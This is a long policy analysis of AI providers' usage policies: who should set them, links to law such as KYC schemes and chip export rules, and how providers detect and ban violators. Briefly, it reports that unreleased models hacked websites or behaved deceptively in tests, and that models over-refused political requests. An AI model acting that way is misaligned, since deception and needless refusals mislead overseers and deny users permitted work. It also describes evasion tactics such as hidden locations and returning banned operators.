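Weakness in one condition compounds weakness in the others. Suppose 100 customers skip a required review. The provider detects 50 of them and closes 40 accounts, but spares ten customers whose business it needs. If 30 of the 40 switch to another model and still skip the review, leakage is 75 per cent and enforcement has stopped only ten of the 100. This calculation leaves out customers who hire reviewers just because the contract requires it, and they may well outnumber those who stop only after a ban.

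## The view that companies should not set such rules

Some critics would object more strongly to usage policies if providers could detect every skipped review, resist pressure from their largest customers and lose no customers to other models, because a few companies would then be deciding how armies, courts and hospitals everywhere may use AI. These critics disagree about who should decide instead. Pentagon officials want the US government to decide, human rights scholars want to hold companies to international law, several American lawyers want legislation, and people outside the United States want a say in rules that American firms write.

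### Officials who reject a vendor's veto

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Security Management, *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, objected to putting the military's rules in the hands of "one private company" (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

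One argument against companies setting rules for military AI is that voters choose the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, but not Anthropic's chief executive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares Anthropic's limits to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing which missions it could fly. Rozenshtein has some sympathy for the limits, but asks readers to imagine a later president whose AI supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. On this view, anyone who supports a vendor's veto should also accept its use by a company whose politics they dislike.

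The F-35 comparison is not quite right, because Lockheed Martin hands over an aircraft, whereas a provider usually runs the model itself and so takes part in each use. That gives the provider a better claim to refuse, as a contractor's engineers might refuse a particular job. It also makes the customer more dependent on the provider. In October, eight months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to run and oversee military AI, especially the data systems. This would weaken vendors' power without requiring them to drop their limits.

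The officials also claim more democratic authority than they have. Congress has set few substantive rules on military AI, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. "All lawful purposes" therefore leaves many decisions to the department that wants to use the model. The department's replacement deal with OpenAI also involved little public deliberation. Tillipman notes that OpenAI amended the terms within days because of a user boycott and an open letter from employees, and that its chief executive announced the changes on social media. Rozenshtein and Daniel Castro both conclude that Congress should set the rules, and ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Castro's argument.

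### Judging policies by human rights law

Human rights scholars care more about whether a rule is justified than about which institution wrote it. They usually test rules against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The covenant binds states, and The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that its standards do not apply directly to private companies. But under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, so scholars use Article 19 as a benchmark.

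Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at the same think tank, turned this benchmark into criteria for usage policies in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*. The criteria concern restrictions on disinformation and rest on the covenant's three requirements, which *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) also sets out:

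- Legality: the rule is clear enough for people to know what it forbids. A ban on "misleading content" would probably fail.
- Legitimacy: the rule serves a recognised aim, such as national security, public order or the rights of others.
- Necessity and proportionality: the rule restricts no more than the aim requires. A provider that refuses all questions about an election, when a warning would do, restricts too much.

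Calvet-Bademunt applied the criteria to the public policies of eight leading providers as of 21 January 2026. The policies often had vague prohibitions, poorly specified theories of harm and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. An earlier report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) also found that eight providers' rules on hate speech and disinformation were mostly vague and not tied to defined aims. Because the two studies share an author and a method, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

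Neither study tested rules on human oversight, but the criteria can be stretched to cover them. Anthropic's reviewer requirement has an obvious legitimate aim, to protect the person the decision affects, and the waiver for wholly favourable decisions is the sort of tailoring that proportionality calls for. The rules do less well on clarity, since Anthropic doesn't define a "meaningful" review and OpenAI leaves nearly everything about the review undefined, but better drafting could fix this. The human rights argument is therefore the mildest of the four objections, because it is an objection to careless provider rules and could even be used to support careful ones.

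### Lawyers who say terms of service are not governance

Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* argues that a company can amend, waive or selectively enforce its terms. It adds that the terms lack transparency and meaningful judicial oversight, and do not bind third parties.

Legislatures also amend statutes, and prosecutors also choose their cases, but they differ from providers in how much they have to do first and in who can remove them if they do it badly. The complaint about judges also needs qualifying, at least in the European Union, where consumer law prohibits unfair contract terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services in light of that law. Under all six, the provider could change the service without notice. Users had to keep the model's outputs within the provider's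 norms or risk losing their accounts, although they had no control over how the model worked. The paper describes such terms as potentially unfair. But it covers consumers, not companies that buy API access, and consumer law would not give the applicant for housing benefit any rights under a contract between the provider and the software firm.

Some lawyers would object to company rules even if the terms were better. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Exercising power well does not guarantee that belief. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can make moderation less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it cannot explain why Meta should have this power over public speech.

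Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, similarly argues that publishing Claude's "constitution", the 79-page document in which Anthropic sets out the model's intended values, makes the company transparent but not accountable. Abiri cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles. The public's version overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning. This suggests that companies could involve the public with little loss of performance, although a sample of Americans would not represent users in Indonesia.

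If legitimacy is defined by belief, Anthropic's rules would become legitimate once people got used to them and accepted them, even though nobody had authorised them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a stricter scale, with a "failing" grade for private actors who exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Usage policies would presumably receive that grade. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not receive the top grade either, since that requires a deliberative legislative process and many of the governments in Geneva are not democracies.

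### Countries without a seat

Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, objects that the important decisions about AI have moved into contracts between American companies and the American government. Most countries take no part in negotiating these contracts, and the people affected have no remedy. Alais describes protections that depend on an executive's goodwill as discretions rather than rights, because the executive can revoke them.

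The wording of the contracts supports this complaint. OpenAI's amended Pentagon deal rules out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In its principles for government work, OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction. Neither would protect a Kenyan in Nairobi from surveillance by the US military, though OpenAI also refuses to support gross violations of human rights.

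Restrictions may also spread across borders without anyone choosing them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports how ten models responded to requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Although the requests came from an Australian internet address, the models refused 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. The Board could not establish the cause, which might lie in the training data.

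Other governments have some power. They can pass laws for their own markets, as the EU has done with the Digital Services Act, under which Anthropic now publishes transparency reports. Some are trying to replace American services altogether. A provider's rule may also match what most governments want. When 163 states voted in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons, a company that refused to build such weapons was arguably closer to what they wanted than the consensus process in Geneva, though those states could not stop the company from reversing its policy.

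### When a refusal to sell becomes a law

OpenAI partly agrees with its critics. Its principles state that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI, but the same document lists uses OpenAI will not support.

The two can be reconciled if the principles only limit what OpenAI itself will sell. OpenAI acknowledges that it is not elected and offers to help courts, auditors and lawmakers understand the technology. A government that dislikes its limits is still free to build its own model or buy another. Even so, OpenAI has to judge which governments are accountable enough to be customers. As written, its ban on automated findings that someone may be arrested would also apply where a legislature had authorised such findings.

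The usual defence of such rules is freedom of contract. Rozenshtein accepts that a company may choose its customers and terms, provided it accepts that it may lose the business. On this view, Anthropic did not dictate anything to the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could buy from another company.

The defence weakens as customers have fewer providers to choose from. Suppose a city council votes, after a public debate, to let software suspend benefit payments automatically, with a human check only if the recipient complains. If one provider refuses, the city can buy from another. But if every capable provider insists on human review before each suspension, the council's decision has no effect, even though no court or higher legislature has overruled it. The recipients may well be better off, but companies that voters can't remove have overridden their elected council. *Using Terms and Conditions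 to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* makes a related point about online platforms, that the legal picture of two equal parties does not hold for large providers.

Freedom of contract is a poor defence of any provider rule strong enough to replace a treaty. Critics also seem to have focused on the wrong rules. When the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's weapons limits, it found other sellers. But several large providers already require some human involvement in decisions about individuals, so that requirement is closer to a private law than the weapons limits are.

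A second defence is that there is often no public rule to defer to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that some AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. In the meantime, a provider still has to decide whether to allow a customer's request, and allowing it is also a choice. This defence seems right for new capabilities that legislators have never considered, but less convincing where they have considered a ban and decided against it. It can be hard to tell which case applies. In either case, the defence justifies a temporary rule, which the company should give up or revise once a legitimate public body has decided.

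### Notice, reasons and appeals

Providers can also answer critics by treating their customers more as a fair public authority would. At present they fall well short.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, about 398,000 appeals and about 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026. An earlier edition records 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about 3 per cent to almost 11 per cent. If 11 per cent of all bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the published figures don't show what it is.

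A banned user appeals by logging in and filling out a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team, according to the company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The same team designs the detection systems and enforces the policy. Waiting for an answer can be expensive for a business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a firm that lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026, with no explanation and no recourse except a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, apparently because the ban was a false positive.

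According to CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic without first giving it due process. Anthropic's customers cannot make the same constitutional claim against the company, because the Fifth Amendment restrains the government and not private companies.

| | Usage policy | Statute in a democracy | Weapons treaty such as the CCW |
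|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new rule | Often about 30 days | Usually a public bill and debate | Negotiation, then each state decides whether to join |
| Reasons for a penalty | At the company's discretion | Normally required, and open to challenge | No standing body that imposes penalties |
| Appeal | To the company's own staff | To an independent court | Between governments; none for individuals |
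| Who can repeal the rule | The company | The legislature | The parties together, though each can leave |

Usage policies compare badly with statutes but less badly with treaties. A soldier or civilian harmed by a breach of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cannot appeal under it, just as an applicant for housing benefit cannot appeal under Anthropic's policy. The treaty does have the advantage that governments agreed to it.

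### Reforms that would answer the critics

Providers could introduce some reforms on their own. Abiri proposes impartial review of decisions, with published timelines and the power to correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users whether a refusal comes from the law, company policy or government pressure, and to disclose how they respond to government requests. Meta began giving users such reasons for removed posts in 2024, so this can clearly be done on a large scale. In JURIST's *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights*, UN experts call on businesses to set up grievance mechanisms for anyone affected by AI-related abuses. That would help the benefit applicant, who has no account to appeal about.

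These changes would largely satisfy the human rights scholars, but they would do little for critics who dispute the company's authority. Abiri therefore also wants rules to be set in institutions that the public already regards as authoritative, for example through binding law or joint regulation by companies and public bodies. For military AI, Rozenshtein suggests that Congress specify which systems the Pentagon may buy and what companies must or must not build into them. Pentagon officials could hardly call such a law a vendor's veto, even if it contained the same two limits that Anthropic wanted.

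An act of Congress would still give no say to people who can't vote for Congress. Alais recommends that excluded countries work through international standards bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, where they can take part without building models or negotiating contracts. This route is realistic but slow, and Alais concedes that a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI systems, binds only those required to use it.

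## The view that provider rules work only as an arm of the law

People who hold the middle position would keep providers' identity checks, monitoring and power to close accounts, but would have a state write the rules and penalise providers that fail to enforce them. Some people who write company policies seem to agree. According to Alais, the designers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, meant it to test practices they hoped binding regulation would eventually require.

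A legal duty would fix two weaknesses of a usage policy. A provider could not waive the rule for a large customer, and a rival in the same country could not win that customer with looser terms. A legal duty would also partly answer the complaint that nobody elected the people who wrote the rule, at least in a democracy.

### The banking model

The usual model is banking, where KYC is a legal duty. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out what the US Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendments require. A bank has to:

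- identify its customers
- assess the risk they pose, and look harder at the riskier ones
- find out who ultimately owns or controls a business customer
- keep monitoring the account
- report suspicious activity to the government

The bank does not have to prove a crime before it passes its suspicion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that both regulates and investigates. A similar arrangement for AI could help with a question that providers can't answer from their own servers. In the housing-benefit example, a provider might notice that the software firm requests more rankings in an hour than a city's caseworkers could read. It could report this to a regulator with the power to demand the city's records and interview the caseworkers.

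The law had little effect until regulators enforced it. Egan and Heim recount that regulators left the reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers who wanted to avoid attention split their money across several days or accounts. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime.

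Banks bear most of the cost. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, while the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN. The comparison is rough, since compliance covers more than customer checks and FinCEN is not the banks' only supervisor. But it suggests why governments like the arrangement and why a small AI company might object to the cost.

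The duties also need regular revision. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes that FinCEN proposed in November to the rules on identifying the owners of business accounts, including one to how often banks must collect the information.

### Checks at cloud companies

Egan and Heim would apply the banking model to companies, mostly cloud companies, that rent out compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Their scheme targets only customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model.

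A cloud company already records how many hours each customer uses its chips, for billing. Under the scheme, it would convert those hours into a number of calculations and compare that number with a threshold set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The company would get a warning when a customer reached 50 per cent of the threshold and another at 80 per cent. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

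The checks resemble those a bank makes on its customers. The cloud company would confirm that the customer is a real company, identify its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and ask in general terms what the compute is for. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's best models need.

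With the Bank of Boston in mind, Egan and Heim want regulators to show early that they will issue "non-trivial penalties" to cloud companies that deliberately breach these duties, though they do not specify an amount. They would also let regulators order a company to stop serving a customer, and they suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

The scheme shares some problems with the banking rules it is modelled on. A developer could split a training run between several cloud companies, much as launderers split deposits, and antitrust law may restrict what those companies can tell one another about their customers. The threshold also goes out of date. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would mean eight- to 64-fold growth over three years. They therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

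A cloud company would also have trouble confirming what a customer does with the compute. Some sell "confidential" services designed so that they cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim accept this because they want to find out who is training powerful models, and they leave large-scale use of finished models for later work. Their scheme could not be used to check whether a caseworker had reviewed a ranking.

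The US government had already considered a broader but shallower check. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify and record the identity of people who apply for accounts. The order was meant to combat malicious cyber activity and was not limited to customers who train AI. Two years later, according to Egan and Heim, cloud companies still did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute, although a new national cybersecurity strategy promised to carry out the order. The government proposed a rule for cloud customers in January 2024, but a proposed rule is not binding.

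### Checks on the buyers of chips

The US government has gone further with chips, where it can use its existing power over exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of some export licences. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the company applying for the licence must list any with links to one or more of eight places, including China and Russia.

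The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a gap that had existed since 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had held that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not import by renting them in a third country.

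Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing capacity. Data centres that work as a single network count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across linked sites.

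In practice, a chip seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. It will matter a great deal how many questions the seller must ask before it can plausibly say it did not know. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive and the chips are then re-exported or transferred.

Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Such a restriction works much like an account ban, because the offender loses access to something it needs. But a government can bind every seller of the controlled chips, so the offender can't switch to a competitor.

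Whatever its effect on Chinese developers, the rule regulates who receives computing power and does not cover how a hospital or an army uses a model. The same is true of the other schemes for checking compute customers. All of these measures are good evidence that a state can make companies check their customers, but only indirect evidence that it could make them enforce human oversight.

Legal backing does not always make a rule last, either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models' parameters. Morrison Foerster recounts that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's reviewer requirement has been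 in place since at least June 2024. A statute would be harder to undo than an agency's rule, but the fate of the Diffusion Rule is a reason not to assume that government rules are more stable than company policies.

### When a published promise becomes enforceable

A private policy can also gain some legal force without a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a provider says that it monitors its customers and bans those who break its rules, but does neither, the FTC could argue that it has deceived people. The provider could then be punished for misrepresenting what it does, even though it adopted the policy voluntarily.

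The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose policies contain the most detailed oversight rules. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began the inquiry in summer 2026 and is looking for possible consumer protection violations. According to Curi (2026), in Axios' *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the demands the FTC sent on 14 October each run to more than 50 pages and ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. These would let the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

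The agency followed up on 26 October by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI's ChatGPT under consumer protection law began earlier, in 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025). State governments can use similar laws, and *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that at least eight have accused OpenAI of deceiving adults and hurting children.

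None of these cases has yet established that a provider must enforce its rules on human oversight. The FTC inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, which is very different from an insurance company skipping a review. Usage policies also consist mostly of instructions to customers. "You must have a qualified reviewer" is a condition of sale, not a promise to the public that the provider will check.

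Relying on deception law could weaken the policies, because a company that promises detailed enforcement gives the FTC more to hold it to than one that promises little. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to delete the promise. A legislature could prevent this by making enforcement compulsory. The FTC can also choose whom to investigate, so the worry that providers enforce their terms selectively applies to the agency too. Curi notes that the FTC's focus on Anthropic seems to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny.

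### Putting the duty on the deployer

The European Union's AI Act directly imposes human oversight requirements on high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. According to Egan and Heim, a bill that Canada's government introduced in 2022 also included human oversight as a principle for high-risk systems.

A legal duty on the deployer doesn't depend on the chain of contracts that makes a usage policy hard to enforce. Suppose a statute requires the city to have a competent caseworker review every housing-benefit ranking. The city then owes that duty directly, even if the software firm never passed on the provider's terms. It can't escape the duty by switching to a provider with looser terms or running an open-weight model on its own computers. The law could also give the applicant a right to complain.

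Providers would still be useful under such a law, but in a smaller role. They could, for example, keep records that help a regulator reconstruct what happened, or cut off a deployer that the regulator has found in breach. This seems to me the most convincing version of the middle position, because the regulator, which can inspect the city's offices, would decide whether the city broke the rule, and the provider, which can switch off the model, would act on that decision.

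### Whether national laws can add up to an agreement

Critics can reply that when a country's companies carry its law abroad, that country is simply exercising its power. The November chip rule fits this description well. BIS (2026) justifies it as necessary to keep American technology from being used in ways that threaten US national security, yet the rule applies to data centres around the world. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. Malaysia has no more say when a department in Washington makes the decision than when a company in San Francisco does.

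Supporters of the middle position answer that many countries could pass similar laws. Banking again offers a precedent. The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations, including some on KYC, and its members write them into their own law. It also names countries whose safeguards fall short and asks members to take extra care with customers from those countries. A separate network of 166 national agencies shares intelligence on suspicious money. Egan and Heim propose a similar international body for compute.

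Governments might agree on a short text on human oversight. It could require, for example, that every refusal of a public benefit be reviewed by someone with the authority to overturn it. Each country would enact the text and require providers in its jurisdiction to help enforce it. Unlike the Geneva talks, the arrangement would not need consensus, so no single government could block it.

Agreement would still be difficult. When Egan and Heim surveyed governments in 2023, Japan saw no need for further AI regulation and Britain was wary of burdening organisations that deploy AI. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that the United States could ultimately enforce their scheme by threatening to withhold chips, in which case the cooperation would rest partly on American power.

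A more serious limit is that this method works best when governments regulate somebody else. Most governments want to stop money laundering, and many may be willing to make insurers and employers pay for reviewers. But the users of autonomous weapons are often governments' own armed forces. A state that opposed a binding treaty in Geneva has little reason to impose the same limits on its army by statute. Congress could still impose them on the Pentagon, as Rozenshtein proposes, but that law would not bind the Russian army.

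## Whether providers can identify customers and detect violations

A provider can enforce a rule only against customers it can identify and violations it can detect, whether it acts voluntarily or because the law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI catch a great deal of abuse, especially when it involves thousands of false accounts or when the request itself breaks the rules. They have more trouble identifying who is behind an intermediary and keeping out people they have banned.

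### Opening an account

The software firm in the housing-benefit example needs a payment method, a location in a country the provider serves, and someone authorized to accept the contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, it must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of Claude. The terms don't commit Anthropic to making such requests, so it can choose whom to check and when, whereas a bank is legally required to identify its customers.

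Payment and location are weak evidence of identity. A card shows that somebody can pay, and an internet address shows where a connection appears to come from. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators it banned in October had hidden their location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Around 2 November, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The limit makes it more expensive to run hundreds of accounts but does not identify who runs them.

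Identity documents are better evidence, but most customers may never have to show them. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity verification for "a few use cases" and certain capabilities, according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that signs of abuse can trigger a check, including unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. A check triggered by suspected abuse comes after the customer has started using the model.

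Even a thorough identity check establishes only who opened the account. In one case in the threat report, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner was a real business that would presumably have passed any such check.

### Approval before use

Until late 2022, OpenAI knew more about what developers were building because it reviewed and registered their applications. Since 20 November 2026, it has again required prior approval for customers with national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes and for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models.

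The rule on intermediaries addresses a serious gap, which is that OpenAI doesn't know who uses its models through a reseller's account. OpenAI can now ask a reseller how it checks its users before letting it start, but only if the reseller applies for approval. Developers don't need approval merely because their product runs on an OpenAI model, so the housing-benefit firm could start selling to cities without telling OpenAI what its software does.

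Anthropic's models block some requests about computer security and biology, including some from people with legitimate reasons to make them. Those people can apply to the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for those it accepts. The prospect of fewer restrictions gives applicants a good reason to cooperate.

Anthropic's usage policy mentions no similar programme for lenders, insurers or public benefits. Anthropic could create one, and ask the housing-benefit firm who will review the rankings and how long each review should take. The firm might not tell the truth, but Anthropic would at least know which customers the reviewer requirement applies to. Vetting all of them would be expensive, though.

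### From an automated flag to an investigation

Once a customer is active, classifiers do most of the routine checking. These automated systems assess requests or answers for signs of forbidden content, and can block an answer before the customer sees it. Anthropic's policy now states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This is sensible, since a virologist might trigger several blocks in a normal day's work.

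Automated detection works best on files whose content has already been identified as forbidden. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse to the US clearing house that handles them. About 84 per cent came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images. A classifier for new images accounted for another 2,018. Only 193 reports concerned other conduct, such as grooming or trafficking. Grooming may be rarer on Claude, but it is also harder to recognise because it is a pattern of behaviour over time.

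Providers can detect some violations only by looking across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful, well-reasoned data analysis. One such prompt may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting answers to train another model.

Human investigators take over when a case looks serious. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they get leads from detection tools, Anthropic's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, then try to establish who the user is and what they were doing. Outside information can be decisive. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hackers. At least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also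 sent phishing messages.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing risky research on a virus. The classifier had stopped every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the subject and a link to a military institute. Investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

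The classifier and the investigators both worked as intended in this case, but customer identification was weak. Anthropic could ban accounts but couldn't stop the people who had opened them from coming back. Investigators also can't review conversations that nobody has kept, and providers cannot monitor some classified government networks at all.

### Warnings, limits and bans

Anthropic now needs less evidence to act against a customer than it did before November. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let the company act "if we learn" of a violation, while the 2026 policy lets it act "if we suspect" one. Anthropic also added two milder measures, warnings and usage limits, to throttling (slowing the account down), suspension and termination.

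When a policy requires human oversight, a provider's best evidence of a violation may be that requests arrive too fast for a person to plausibly be reviewing them. A provider that waited for proof would rarely act. If it acts on suspicion, some honest customers will lose access, so it matters a great deal whether Anthropic starts with a warning or a ban.

Business customers have somewhat more protection. Their contract lets Anthropic suspend them if it "reasonably believes" they have broken the usage policy, but to end the contract for a material breach, it must normally give them 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach. They can also take a dispute to binding arbitration, where someone outside the company decides it. However, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension, so a firm whose product stopped working for a week would gain little from winning.

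Customers may not notice some of the milder measures. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a backlash over silently downgrading requests to Fable 5, then its newest model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company promised to inform users when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national security concerns. Customers can't challenge a restriction, or correct the behaviour that caused it, if they don't know about it.

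OpenAI has had similar problems with notice. On 8 November many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. They included people paying $200 a month, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 (*ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户*, 2026). OpenAI told users how to appeal but did not explain the closures or say how many there were. Its help centre listed only general grounds, including failure to complete identity verification. Users suspected a crackdown on resale or a clear-out before the new usage policy, but 机器之心 treats these explanations as speculation. It also reports that OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

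### What the ban figures show

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years, shown in the table below. The first set comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from Anthropic (2025), the third from Anthropic (2026), and the fourth from the July 2026 update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
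| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. It may have gained users, improved its detection or faced more false accounts, and outsiders can't separate these causes using the totals alone. A change in what Anthropic counts could explain some of the longer trend. In August 2025 it described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, while the January 2026 edition also mentioned its terms of service and regional restrictions. Because the January edition already used the broader description, the change is unlikely to explain the latest jump.

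The total also counts accounts rather than people. An operator who loses 5,000 false accounts adds 5,000 to it, while an insurer that ignores the reviewer requirement for a million patients would add one. The total is therefore very weak evidence of how well Anthropic enforces its rules on human oversight. OpenAI's threat reports count networks instead. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but does not indicate how many it missed.

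### What investigators have caught

OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 on two covert influence operations shows how much users can reveal about themselves. The Iranian operation got almost 100 articles published under invented names, and the Russian one ran a sham research centre aimed at Latin American countries. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators mainly used OpenAI's models to write internal reports telling a superior what the operation was doing, which are documents a weapons inspector would rarely get. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use the models to write campaign material.

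A violation can also be invisible in the requests a provider receives. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, but the studio was advertising the service as fully human, so the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Providers have the same difficulty detecting when a customer has skipped a human review.

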